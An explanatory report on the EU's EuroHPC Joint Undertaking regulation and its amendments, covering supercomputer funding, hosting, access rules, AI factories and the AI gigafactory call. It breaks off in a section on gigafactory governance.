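# The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Regulation (EU) 2021/1173, AI Factories and AI Gigafactories

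## The Joint Undertaking: who pays for, owns and uses Europe's public supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers with European and national public money and shares out the computing time on them. It works under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). The Council, where the governments of the member states sit, has since amended that law twice, mainly because of artificial intelligence. *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) gave EuroHPC the task of developing AI factories, which are supercomputers for training AI models together with the data centres, services and skilled staff around them. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allowed it to support AI gigafactories, much larger facilities that mostly private consortia are to build.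 The policy aim is strategic autonomy, by which the EU means not depending on outside powers for critical technology.

A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors, linked by a very fast network, working on one problem at once. Engineers measure its speed in floating point operations per second (flops), which are arithmetic operations. An exascale machine performs at least 10<sup>18</sup> per second. If everyone on Earth did one sum per second, they would need about four years to match one second of its work. Weather forecasters, drug designers and car makers use supercomputers for simulation, and developers of large AI models use them for training.

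A joint undertaking is a legal person that the EU creates to run part of its research spending with partners who also pay. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides for such bodies. Under Article 188, the Council sets them up on a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive, after asking the European Parliament for a non-binding opinion. The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) counts eleven for research and innovation under the 2021–2027 budget, on subjects from railways to microchips. Most of them pair the Commission with industry. EuroHPC also has countries as members, and together they owe about as much as the Union does. Legal personality matters more for EuroHPC than for a body that only hands out grants, because EuroHPC has to own machines, sign contracts for them and, if necessary,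 go to court over them.

### The 2021 re-foundation

The Council founded EuroHPC in October 2018 to run until the end of 2026, with money from the Union's 2014–2020 budget. A new seven-year budget brought new spending programmes in 2021, and EuroHPC needed a legal basis that matched them. The Council also wanted a bigger body, and the Union's target contribution rose from €536 million under the old budget to more than €3 billion under the new one. European Sources Online's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* dates the Commission's proposal to 18 September 2020 and the Council's adoption to 13 July 2021. The new regulation repealed the old one, but EuroHPC kept its staff, contracts, assets and debts.

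EuroHPC may launch calls for proposals and tenders until the end of 2027, or until the end of 2028 in justified cases. It will continue to exist until 31 December 2033 so that it can close the last grants and look after the supercomputers.

The Joint Undertaking's members are the Union, the Participating States and a few private associations. The 2021 list of states has all 27 EU countries plus Iceland and Norway, with Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Turkey eligible once they join one of the EU programmes that fund EuroHPC. Others may apply. The first private members were two industry and research associations, one for supercomputing technology and one for data, AI and robotics. A quantum industry consortium has since joined.

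EuroHPC's work is divided into "pillars", and each amendment has added to them. In 2021 there were seven: administration; infrastructure (buying, upgrading and running machines); federation, which links the machines and gives users a single point of entry; technology research; applications; skills and wider use; and international cooperation. AI factories became the eighth in 2024. In 2026 the Council of the European Union added AI gigafactories and quantum technologies, bringing the total to ten. The quantum pillar covers communication and sensing as well as computers, from basic research to industrial production. Its yearly research programme must include projects up to level 5 on the EU's nine-step scale of technological readiness (roughly, a technology that works in a realistic setting), and the Union pays all eligible costs of those projects.

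### The budget

The Union's money comes from three programmes, each with its own ceiling.

| Programme | 2021 ceiling | 2026 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe (research) | €900 million | €1,660 million |
| Digital Europe Programme (deployment of digital technology) | €1,981.3 million | €2,142.3 million |
| Connecting Europe Facility (networks) | €200 million | €320 million |
| Total | €3,081.3 million | €4,122.3 million |

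The total grew by about a third, and nearly three quarters of the growth comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Under the 2021 text, that money could have funded only research and innovation grants, while machines were paid for from Digital Europe. The 2026 amendment deleted those earmarks and made the split between programmes indicative, though each programme's own rules still apply. Of the Horizon Europe sum, €160 million must go to quantum research. In a note on the draft, the Council of the European Union described this as a transfer from Horizon Europe's existing quantum funds, so it is not new money for the field.

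Participating States must as a group at least match the Union's contribution, and they decide among themselves how much each pays. Private members must contribute at least €900 million. The Union alone pays the administrative costs, up to €92 million. If everybody paid in full, EuroHPC would have roughly €9 billion. Since 2026 the Union may exceed the ceiling on its contribution with money from the same three programmes, provided that other members match the addition.

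### The life of a machine

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is Europe's first exascale supercomputer and has been through every stage except the last.

Each new machine starts with a call for expressions of interest. Organisations with the buildings, power and staff to run a supercomputer bid to become its hosting entity. They must be in an EU member state, so Norway can help pay for a machine but cannot host one. A country that already hosts a high-end or mid-range machine must wait at least five years from its selection before it bids for the next generation. For quantum computers the wait is two years. The rule spreads machines across more countries but somewhat disadvantages the most experienced centres.

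The Governing Board, on which the Commission and the Participating States sit, then picks the host with the help of independent experts. It considers the quality of the site and of the service to users, the bidder's experience, and the total cost of ownership, which is the purchase price plus all running costs for as long as EuroHPC owns the machine. It also requires written proof that the host's government, or the group of governments behind the bid, will cover the costs that the Union does not. The Board chose Jülich in June 2022.

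EuroHPC must then sign a hosting agreement before it starts to buy anything. The agreement fixes the host's share of the cost, the level of service, the method for counting hours and the terms for later transferring ownership of the machine. The Court of Justice of the European Union has jurisdiction over disputes. EuroHPC then runs the tender, using technical specifications from the host's application, and must consider the security of the supply chain when it chooses a supplier. For JUPITER, it signed a €273 million contract in October 2023 with ParTec, a German firm, and Eviden, part of the French group Atos.

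After an acceptance test, the host operates the machine and sends the Governing Board an audit report every January. JUPITER opened in September 2025. Two months later it reached one exaflop (10<sup>18</sup> operations per second) and ranked fourth in the TOP500, the twice-yearly list of the world's fastest known supercomputers.

Five years after a high-end machine's acceptance test, EuroHPC may transfer it to its host, sell it or scrap it. For JUPITER, that means about 2030 at the earliest. A host that takes over a machine pays EuroHPC the residual value. If a machine cost €300 million and lost value evenly over six years, the host would owe €50 million after five years. Read literally, the clause requires the host to pay the whole remaining value even though its government paid for half of the machine. The hosting agreement sets the method of calculation, and a careful host presumably negotiates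 this.

### Three kinds of machine

The 2021 Regulation divides classical supercomputers by performance and purpose, and the division settles who owns them.

| Type | Minimum standard | Owner | Union pays at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | Exascale | EuroHPC | 50% of purchase and of running costs |
| Mid-range | A tenth of high-end performance | EuroHPC and the contributing states jointly | 35% of purchase and of running costs |
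| Industrial-grade | Mid-range, with stricter security and confidentiality for companies | EuroHPC, alone or with a private consortium | 35% of purchase only |

EuroHPC owns quantum computers and the AI-optimised supercomputers introduced by the 2024 amendment, and the Union pays up to half of their cost, as it does for high-end supercomputers. Ownership is not divided according to who pays. Germany has contributed as much to JUPITER as the Union has, but it receives computing time rather than a share of ownership.

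### Who gets the time

Under the basic rule in Article 17, the Union's share of a supercomputer's computing time equals its share of the cost. JUPITER, for example, cost €500 million to buy and operate for about six years. The Union paid €250 million through EuroHPC, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid €125 million each. The Union therefore gets half of JUPITER's computing time, which is also the legal maximum for a high-end machine.

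Article 18 limits commercial use to 20% of the Union's time. Since the Union has half of the machine's time, EuroHPC may sell at most 10% of the total. Buyers pay a market price that the Governing Board sets, and EuroHPC spends the income on its operating costs.

The Union's share of computing time matches its share of the cost, which includes running costs for high-end machines but only the purchase price for industrial-grade ones. Suppose a machine costs €300 million to buy and €200 million to run. If it is high-end and the Union pays half the purchase price but none of the running costs, the Union pays €150 million of the €500 million total and gets 30% of the time. If it is industrial-grade, the Union can pay €105 million, which is 35% of the purchase price but 21% of the total, and still get 35% of the time. Private partners in an industrial-grade machine therefore subsidise the Union's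 hours, which may help explain why the arrangement needs companies with a strong reason to want a public partner.

Most users of the Union's computing time pay nothing. It is free for public-sector users, such as universities and government agencies. It is also free for companies working on projects funded by Horizon Europe or Digital Europe, or on proposals that earned a Seal of Excellence, the EU's label for good proposals it had no money to fund. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) may also use it free for their own innovation, "where appropriate". As a rule, applicants go through peer review in calls that stay open all year. All these users except SMEs doing private innovation must follow open-science rules and share what they learn. For example, a large car maker gets free hours for a Horizon Europe project but must share the results, and it pays the market rate to simulate its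 next model.

Fast-growing firms that have outgrown the SME category, such as a scale-up with 400 employees, have no clear right to free time on EuroHPC machines. In 2026 the Council of the European Union named start-ups and scale-ups among the main intended users of the machines, but it did not change the free-use clause in Article 17, which mentions only SMEs.

The Governing Board sets separate rules that let projects of strategic importance to the Union skip the ordinary queue. One example is Destination Earth, a digital model of the planet. At the Union's request, EuroHPC's Executive Director must also grant direct access in emergencies, or where the Union considers it essential for security and defence. Ordinary users must live or have their seat in the EU or in a country associated with Horizon Europe or Digital Europe, though the Board can admit others if that serves the Union's interests.

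All of this applies only to the Union's half of the computing time. Germany allocates the other half of JUPITER's time, and countries that host a machine together divide their share as they choose. The 20% limit on sales does not apply to the host countries' time, but Article 16 does. It reserves every EuroHPC machine except the industrial ones primarily for publicly funded research, public-sector work and innovation by smaller firms, regardless of who allocates the time.

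### Votes on the Governing Board

The Commission and each Participating State send one representative to the Board. Private members may attend and speak but have no vote. The Board tries for consensus and votes only if that fails. Under Article 6 of the Annex the Union then holds 50% of the votes as a single block, and the subject decides how the states divide the rest:

- On general administration, which includes the appointment of the Executive Director, the access conditions and the commercial fee, all Participating States have equal votes. A decision needs the Union and at least half of the states' votes.
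- On purchasing plans and the choice of hosts, only EU member states vote beside the Union. A decision needs the Union and 55% of those states, representing 65% of their population.
- On the tender for a particular machine, the winning offer and the machine's later transfer, votes follow money, and a decision needs 75% of all votes.
- On research, skills and the links between machines, the Board votes twice: first with equal votes and a 55% threshold among the states, then by the population rule.

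The Union can block any decision but cannot pass one alone. For JUPITER, the Union and Germany, the only national payer, each hold 50% of the votes, so neither can reach the required 75% without the other. When several countries pay, the largest contributor tends to dominate. If three countries cover 60%, 30% and 10% of the national half, they hold 30, 15 and 5 votes out of 100. The Union and the first country together have 80 votes and can ignore the rest, while the Union and the two smaller contributors have only 70, short of the 75 needed. The population rule also favours large countries. In ordinary Council votes, at least four states are needed to block a decision on population grounds, but EuroHPC's statutes contain no such safeguard, so Germany, France and Italy could together block the choice of a host. For AI gigafactories, the 2026 amendment likewise weights votes by population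 for the selection and by financial contribution for some later decisions.

### What the members have paid

The European Court of Auditors gave EuroHPC's 2024 accounts a clean opinion, but contributions were far below target. By the Court's figures, the Union had contributed €915.2 million (29% of its target) under the 2021–2027 programmes by the end of 2024, and the Participating States €139.8 million (5% of theirs). The private members had reported €2.8 million towards their €900 million target, or about 0.3%.

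The states' figure looks worse than it is. It leaves out money they pay directly to contractors and grant recipients, and large purchases make spending uneven from year to year. EuroHPC had also postponed or cancelled other investments in 2024 to free money for the first AI factories, so it committed only 22% of that year's Digital Europe investment budget, down from 89% in 2023. Under the older programmes, where projects are further along, the states had reached 49%.

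The private members have fallen short for a different reason, mostly the design of the scheme. They contribute in kind, by bearing part of the costs of the projects they join. But they cannot take part in Digital Europe investments such as supercomputers and AI factories, which make up some 70% of EuroHPC's activity. That leaves them innovation grants, which are about 3% of the Horizon Europe money, or €27 million of the original €900 million. Even if the private members had matched all of it, they would have been €873 million short of their target. The auditors, who had given the same warning in earlier years, concluded that EuroHPC would miss the target unless the financing rules or the target changed. Under the previous budget, the private members reached 5% of a target less than half the size.

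EuroHPC may also struggle to spend its money. Of the 39 extra posts that the Commission granted it in 2021, 14 were still vacant at the end of 2024, a year after the last should have been filled. By then its cash surplus had grown to €904.7 million, and it had paid out only 27% of its 2024 budget for grants under the old research programme. EuroHPC said that its checks on recipients' reports had run late, which pushed the payments into 2025. The auditors also drew attention to advances that EuroHPC had paid to a supplier in financial difficulty. EuroHPC estimated that up to €88.4 million could be at risk.

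The Council amended the law in January 2026, less than three months after the auditors' report came out. The amendment raised the Union's contribution by a billion euros but did not change the private members' target or the rule on how they may meet it.

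## AI factories: the 2024 amendment and what it has produced

The first amendment, in 2024, added AI factories to EuroHPC's tasks but gave it no new money. It followed an announcement by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 13 September 2023 that European AI start-ups would be able to train their models on the Union's public supercomputers. The Commission sent the Council a draft on 24 January 2024. The Council adopted the amendment on 17 June, and it took effect on 9 July (EuroHPC JU, 2024). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) came without an impact assessment or a consultation, and the Commission meant to pay for the factories from EuroHPC's existing funds. The Council wanted the amendment to apply at about the same time as the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force that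 August.

### What the 2021 text did not allow

Start-ups could use EuroHPC machines before the amendment. In March 2024 EuroHPC JU (2024) was inviting them to apply for computing time under a call for AI and data-intensive applications. The Commission launched a competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, in November 2023. According to LUMI, the consortium behind a large machine in northern Finland, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million hours of computing on that machine and on Leonardo in Italy.

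But EuroHPC had no legal category for machines meant mainly for AI, and no clear basis for funding a support service built around start-ups. The 2021 text also limited upgrades of older machines. In the amendment's recitals, the Council of the European Union called tailored computing power and services for AI "not feasible" under the old rules. The Commission had written more mildly in its explanatory memorandum that the old rules did "not specifically foresee" them. The Commission's wording is probably closer to the truth, because EuroHPC ordered JUPITER under those rules in October 2023, and its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, suit that work well.

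### What counts as an AI factory

The new Article 2(3b) defines an AI factory as an organisation with an AI-optimised supercomputer, or an AI section of a larger one, and an associated data centre to hold the training data. It must offer dedicated access to the supercomputer and AI support services, such as help with spreading a program over thousands of processors or testing a finished model. It must also attract and train people who can use the supercomputer. It may be "centralised or distributed", so several countries can run one together.

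The AI-optimised supercomputer is only the hardware part of an AI factory. Under the Council's definition, it must be designed primarily for training large general-purpose models and for emerging AI applications. It has no minimum speed, whereas a high-end supercomputer must reach exascale.

EuroHPC JU inaugurated Arrhenius, an ordinary mid-range supercomputer in Sweden, in September 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Sweden's AI factory, MIMER, is to have a separate machine in Linköping. Arrhenius uses the same family of Nvidia chips as JUPITER, so it can train AI models too. But it comes under the funding and ownership rules for mid-range machines, while MIMER's machine qualifies for the higher Union share.

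The Council added Article 9(5a) for centres that already host a EuroHPC supercomputer and want to become AI factories, a case the Commission's draft did not cover. Such a centre must answer a call, compete under criteria that include those for new AI machines, and show that its supercomputer has enough computing power to train large general-purpose models. The article sets no minimum, so the Governing Board decides how much is enough.

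The Board has also been generous in what it counts as an existing supercomputer. In December 2024 it chose Pharos, the Greek factory, on the basis of the DAEDALUS supercomputer. A table on IPEX, the document exchange of the EU's parliaments, lists DAEDALUS both as an existing machine and as "currently under deployment". DAEDALUS entered the TOP500 in 31st place in June 2026, and the EuroHPC JU inaugurated it on 19 October 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). France's factory depends on Alice Recoque, Europe's second exascale computer, which will not arrive until 2027.

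The regulation leaves a small gap for factories of this type. Article 9(6a) obliges a host to create a one-stop shop, a single place where users can get help, and Article 12a lets the Union share the cost of support services, but both apply only to AI-optimised supercomputers that EuroHPC buys under the new rules. The Council made the full range of services a condition for existing hosts too, but only in a recital, which is not binding. In practice EuroHPC treats the one-stop shop as part of every factory.

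### Funding, hosts and upgrades

Article 12a limits the Union's share of an AI-optimised supercomputer's costs to 50%. LUMI-AI, the new machine for Finland's factory, costs €387.8 million. The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (2026) reports that EuroHPC pays half and a consortium of Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pays the other half, so each side owes €193.9 million. IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe’s Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026) puts Czechia's part at €7.37 million, which is about 1.9% of the total. If the partners divide their hours by contribution, Czechia will control about 1.9% of the machine's time. Its researchers and firms can also compete for time in the Union's half.

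The Council specified that running costs include AI support services, which the Commission had left open. If a machine costs €200 million to buy, €100 million to power and maintain, and €40 million for the staff who help users, the Union can pay €170 million because these services are included. If they were excluded, it could pay €150 million, and the host's government would have to pay all €40 million for staff.

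Candidates to host an AI-optimised supercomputer must meet five extra selection criteria: a nearby data centre or a very fast connection to one, a convincing plan for serving AI start-ups and researchers, an experienced support team, plans to cooperate with other AI factories and EU projects, and the ability to develop talent.

The Commission's draft allowed AI-optimised machines only in centres that already hosted a EuroHPC supercomputer. The Council opened this to any supercomputing centre in the Union, without which the later winners in Vienna, Bucharest and Vilnius could hardly have bid. It also raised the minimum time before EuroHPC can transfer, sell or scrap a machine from four years to five, which is a long time for AI chips.

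The Commission had concluded that the 2021 limits on upgrades, which were meant to keep money for new machines, were a mistake. Chip shortages during the pandemic had delayed EuroHPC's machines by up to two years, so they still had much of their working life ahead, and upgrading them was cheaper than replacing them. Article 15 now lets EuroHPC upgrade any machine it owns or co-owns, including specifically for AI. The Union pays the same percentage of the purchase cost as it did for the original machine, adjusted for that machine's remaining lifetime. Barcelona's factory relies on such an upgrade to the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. In Italy, an upgrade of Leonardo called LISA first appeared in the TOP500 in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*.

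### Getting time on a machine

Article 16(2a) requires the Governing Board to set special access conditions for AI machines, with dedicated access for start-ups and SMEs. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three current access routes for industry, and EuroHPC also runs one for science. All four are free.

| Route | Intended users | Size and duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Beginners, SMEs and start-ups | Small; one to three months | First come, first served, within two working days |
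| Fast Lane | SMEs and start-ups that know supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU hours; up to three months | Within four working days |
| Large Scale | Industrial AI projects | More than 50,000 GPU hours; up to a year | Evaluation after one of two deadlines a month |
| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | Six months | Peer review; access within a month of the deadline |

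A GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. The Fast Lane maximum of 50,000 GPU hours would run 23 processors continuously for three months, which suits a firm adapting an existing model to its own data. The largest factories are to have about 25,000 processors, and a machine that size would use 50,000 GPU hours in two hours.

The industrial routes together may use up to 30% of the Union's computing time, according to slides from EuroHPC JU (2025). On a machine where the Union has half the hours, that is 15% of the total. In practice, the "dedicated access" in the law is therefore a maximum share, with no guaranteed minimum for start-ups.

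### The "trustworthy and ethical" condition

Article 16(2a) also limits eligibility to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI "in line with Union values". In the amendment, the Council did not define these terms, name anyone to check compliance or attach a penalty. Union values are presumably those in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, such as human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, which can be interpreted in many ways.

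The calls add little detail on this. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes a check of eligibility and technical fit, with no separate ethics review. In the science call, EuroHPC JU (2025) promises a focus on ethical AI, but the three criteria are excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. On the industrial routes, winners of the European Innovation Council's accelerator challenge, an EU funding scheme for start-ups, skip further evaluation. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list users' general duties as acknowledging the computing time in publications, helping to publicise the results and filing a final report. These duties do not include testing a finished model for dangerous abilities. The word "ethical" already appears in LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Access Call for AI and Data-Intensive Applications*, which covers the older access route.

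The AI Act does not supply the missing test. The Council referred to it only in the recitals of the amendment, and compliance with it is not a condition of access. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model or product reaches the market, which is the stage that AI factories mainly serve. Article 16(2a) could therefore have covered work that the Act does not. As EuroHPC applies it, the condition is mostly a declaration, though it gives EuroHPC a legal ground for refusing an application. EuroHPC could easily refuse a company that wanted to train a system to read its employees' emotions, which the AI Act bans with narrow exceptions. A model that finds flaws in software would be harder to judge, because both defenders and attackers can use it and neither the law nor the call pages offer reviewers any guidance.

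It is also unclear whether the condition binds national governments when they allocate their own half of the hours. The condition appears in a paragraph about rules that the Governing Board makes under Article 17, which deals with the Union's share of the hours.

The lack of a safety review matters little for small projects. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If each processor does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, a plausible rate for JUPITER's generation of chips, a full Fast Lane allocation provides about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of that threshold. A machine with 25,000 such processors, used only for this, would reach the threshold in about twelve days. Any serious safety check would therefore belong in the Large Scale route.

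### Sites and machines

EuroHPC opened two calls for AI Factory hosts on 10 September 2024 (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls*, 2024). It chose seven sites that December, in Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden. In March 2025 it added sites in Austria, Bulgaria, France, Poland and Slovenia, and a second site in Germany. In October 2025 it added sites in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania, and second sites in Poland and Spain, bringing the total to 19 factories in 16 countries.

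Countries without a factory can have an "antenna", a national support office with remote access to a factory's supercomputer. An antenna may also buy a small amount of computing equipment for adapting and testing models. EuroHPC selected 13 of 14 proposals, according to Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU research money. Seven are in EU countries (Belgium, Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and Slovakia) and six are outside the EU (Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom). AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025) reported that the Union is paying about €55 million and the states are matching it. The combined funding averages roughly €8.5 million per antenna.

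Choosing sites has gone much faster than installing machines. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes a plan for 15 new AI-optimised supercomputers and one major upgrade, intended to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold. The factories and antennas have together mobilised €2.6 billion. In January 2026, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) reported that three factories were to use machines from earlier EuroHPC programmes (JUPITER, DAEDALUS and Alice Recoque), six were lending out older machines while they waited for new ones or for upgrades, and the other ten were still waiting for a machine.

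When EuroHPC picked the first seven sites, Data Center Dynamics reported that five new machines would be in place by the end of 2026. LUMI-AI, one of the five, will arrive in the second half of 2027. Its contract, signed in August 2026, was only the sixth for an AI factory, leaving about ten of the 16 planned systems without a contract. The Next Web considers LUMI-AI's timetable fairly standard for a large supercomputer, and EuroHPC notes that start-ups are using older machines in the meantime. Both points are fair, but the ten sites without an older machine had none to lend, and a year's delay does more harm in AI than in weather forecasting because the chips become outdated so quickly.

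The spread of sites is also open to criticism. One large training run needs many processors in one place, and a Playground or Fast Lane user can request time on only one system. Fifteen new machines in more than a dozen countries therefore serve many medium-sized projects better than a single very large project. Even a factory with 25,000 processors is suited to mid-range models, which is part of the case for AI gigafactories. To address the cost of spreading, EuroHPC uses antennas, which extend the network without "a dedicated supercomputer every time". Local support may also be worth more than larger machines to small firms, the programme's main users.

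### Use and usability

A start-up that is granted supercomputer time may still struggle to use it. *AI Factories: It's time to rethink the Cloud-HPC divide*, cited here as *AI Factories* (2025), contrasts supercomputers with commercial clouds, where customers rent ready-made services. Supercomputer users typically work directly on the hardware through specialist tools for queueing jobs and storing files, and the systems do not separate different customers' work well. The paper argues that retraining ordinary data analysts as supercomputing experts is unrealistic, so the factories should combine the hardware of a supercomputer with the convenience of a cloud. EuroHPC has accepted at least part of this argument. It lists cloud access among the factories' key ingredients, offers beginners guidance through the Playground route, and funds a project called MINERVA to give AI users technical support.

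EuroHPC's usage figures do not yet show how well this works, because they cover all uses of its machines since December 2021, including conventional simulation. By January 2026, EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects (a node is one of the many computers in a supercomputer, often with several GPUs).

The clearest example of a large model from a start-up also predates the factories. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company and Grand Challenge winner, trained TildeOpen on LUMI and released it in 2025. The open model has 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and focuses on smaller European languages. An equal share of the Grand Challenge prize would be 2 million hours, or 40 times the Fast Lane maximum. EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* (2026) announced two success stories for a webinar on the AI factory calls in November 2026, one from the life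 sciences and one from atmospheric physics.

Better figures may come from a €25 million call for coordinating the factories and antennas. ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU launches call for proposals to strengthen European AI ecosystem* (2026) announced the call in April 2026, 16 months after EuroHPC began selecting factories. The call text on EU Funding Assistance requires the winning consortium to identify and collect common indicators of the factories' impact.

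## AI gigafactories: the 2026 amendment and the call for bids

In February 2025, seven months after the AI factories amendment took effect, the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment in Europe. The plan included a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, because even the largest AI factories are mainly suited to mid-range models. BeBeez, a financial news site, reported that the EU wanted three to five sites with 100,000 AI chips each.

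EuroHPC collected informal expressions of interest until 20 June 2025. The European Commission counted 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states. Expressing interest required little and was not binding. By June 2026, only about ten groups were likely to bid, at most one per country, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. At least two of them were reconsidering in case the project became much smaller.

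The Commission proposed the necessary amendment to EuroHPC's law on 15 July 2025. In slides from earlier that year, EuroHPC JU had suggested public grants of up to 35% of the cost of computing equipment. The proposal set the Union's share at 17%, or 34% in total if the states match it. The Council of the European Union added joint procurement with the states and clearer rules on using EU recovery money. It adopted the amendment on 16 January 2026, and the new rules took effect on 20 January.

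EuroHPC first planned to open the call for bids at the end of 2025. Agence Europe then reported a delay to January or February 2026, and EuroHPC opened the call on 30 July. A researcher at the think tank Interface told The Next Web that they thought they had lost count of the delays.

### What makes a gigafactory

The new Article 2(3c) defines an AI gigafactory as a large facility that can handle the full lifecycle of very large AI models, "from development to large-scale inference" (running a finished model for its users). The facility must have AI computing capacity, a data centre, secure cloud access, support services, and sustainable energy and water systems.

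| | AI factory | AI gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to about 25,000 processors | Three to four times the largest AI factory |
| Main purpose | Training mid-range models and supporting start-ups and researchers | Developing very large models and running them at scale |
| Builder | EuroHPC, with a public host | A consortium, mostly of companies |
| Union pays at most | 50% of purchase and running costs | 17% of computing equipment |
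| Owner of the equipment | EuroHPC | The consortium, apart from any share that EuroHPC buys |

The law sets no chip count. Article 12b, which contains most of the gigafactory rules, refers only to "the scale of an AI gigafactory". The "three to four times" comes from a recital, and the 100,000 chips come from policy papers. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets a minimum of 75,000 processors for a medium-sized site and 100,000 for a large one, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. JUPITER has about 24,000 by the same measure. A site with newer chips needs fewer of them, so 25,000 chips that each do the work of four H100s are enough for a large gigafactory.

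An AI factory may grow into a gigafactory, but the Union's earlier support then counts towards the 17% limit on Union funding. If LUMI-AI in Finland became part of a gigafactory with €4 billion of computing equipment, the limit would be €680 million. EuroHPC's €193.9 million share of LUMI-AI would count towards that, leaving €486.1 million.

### Who builds it and who pays

The consortium can be a group of organisations bound by contract or a new company, and it must be established in the Union for at least five years. Its coordinator signs the hosting agreement with EuroHPC and must have its headquarters in the Union and be controlled by people or firms established there. An existing EuroHPC host may be the coordinator. The consortium also names a hosting entity, based in a member state, to run the site.

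A chip supplier may join the consortium, but the hosting agreement must then contain stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest. If no technology supplier joins, the consortium must choose its suppliers through a fair and open tender. A chip supplier therefore has a reason to join, since members may be able to avoid a tender. EuroHPC can also negotiate framework contracts for scarce parts such as AI processors, which the consortia may use.

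Under Article 12b(5), the Union may pay up to 17% of capital expenditure on computing infrastructure. The Participating States must at least match the Union's contribution, and the consortium covers the rest and all running costs. For €4 billion of equipment, the Union can pay up to €680 million. If the states also pay €680 million, the consortium must pay the remaining €2.64 billion.

The 17% applies only to computing. In answers to questions before the call, EuroHPC JU said this covers processors, memory, storage, networks, racks, dedicated cooling and software, but not the building or general site utilities. If those cost another €1 billion, the Union's maximum falls to 13.6% of the total investment and the consortium's bill rises to €3.64 billion, excluding electricity.

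Seven such sites would need €4.76 billion from the Union, about €640 million more than EuroHPC's basic ceiling for all its work. Besides matched top-ups from EuroHPC's three usual programmes, the amendment allows money from other EU programmes, with "commensurate" contributions from other members. Both routes depend on someone providing the funds, and most of the money promised in the call would come from the next EU budget.

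### Buying time instead of equipment

The law lets the Union commit to buying computing time instead of paying for equipment. EuroHPC had said that bidders could choose between the two, but the call offers only the purchase commitment, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes.

This protects the public buyer, because EuroHPC pays nothing until the site has passed a technical audit and never owns outdated chips. But EuroHPC also gives up an asset, since buying part of the equipment would have made it the owner of that part for at least five years. If ownership had then passed to the consortium, the Union would have received extra computing time worth the equipment's remaining value.

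A guaranteed purchase is worth less to the consortium than the same sum paid in advance. If the Union spends €680 million in equal instalments over five years, and the consortium's capital costs 8% a year, the payments are worth about €543 million on opening day, or 13.6% of a €4 billion equipment bill. EuroHPC had said before the call that it would adjust the payments for the cost of capital, but the tender limits total purchase costs to 17% of the equipment bill, so EuroHPC seems to have dropped the adjustment. A signed public contract should still help the consortium borrow, but the consortium has to raise the construction money before the payments begin.

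### Who gets the computing time

As with supercomputers, the Union and the states receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. If the Union bought 17% of the equipment, it would get 17% of the hours, and the consortium would pay for the electricity and staff needed to provide them. With a guaranteed purchase, the number of hours depends on the price in the winning bid.

Under the call, a large gigafactory is to start with at least 40,000 processors and €400 million of public money, half of it from the Union. At an assumed price of €4 per processor hour, the public money would buy 100 million hours over five years, or 5.7% of what the site could deliver in that time. The Union's share would be 50 million hours.

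The Union's computing time on gigafactories is free for much the same users as on EuroHPC's supercomputers. But for gigafactories the law lists scale-ups alongside SMEs, so a scale-up with 400 employees, too large to be an SME, has a clear right to free time. The Governing Board must also reserve capacity for EU-funded research projects, and it must intervene if one type of user gets far more or less time than its demand justifies.

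Article 12b(11) allows free access for European projects that develop open frontier models, meaning highly advanced models that public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe can use. EuroHPC would choose the projects through an open competition. The provision is optional, and the first phase leaves little computing time for such projects. At large sites, EuroHPC plans to spend about 60% of the purchased time on computing and development platforms and the rest on ready-made AI services. In the example, the Union would have 30 million hours for training, enough to use the whole site for about a month in five years. The consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide a large block of processors at once.

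### Vetoes and votes

Each gigafactory has a public governance body that includes the Commission and the states that fund the site. The consortium manages the site but needs the body's approval for access deals with non-EU entities that might raise security or autonomy concerns. It also needs approval for major changes to ownership or finances, for moving critical assets out of the Union, and for any significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

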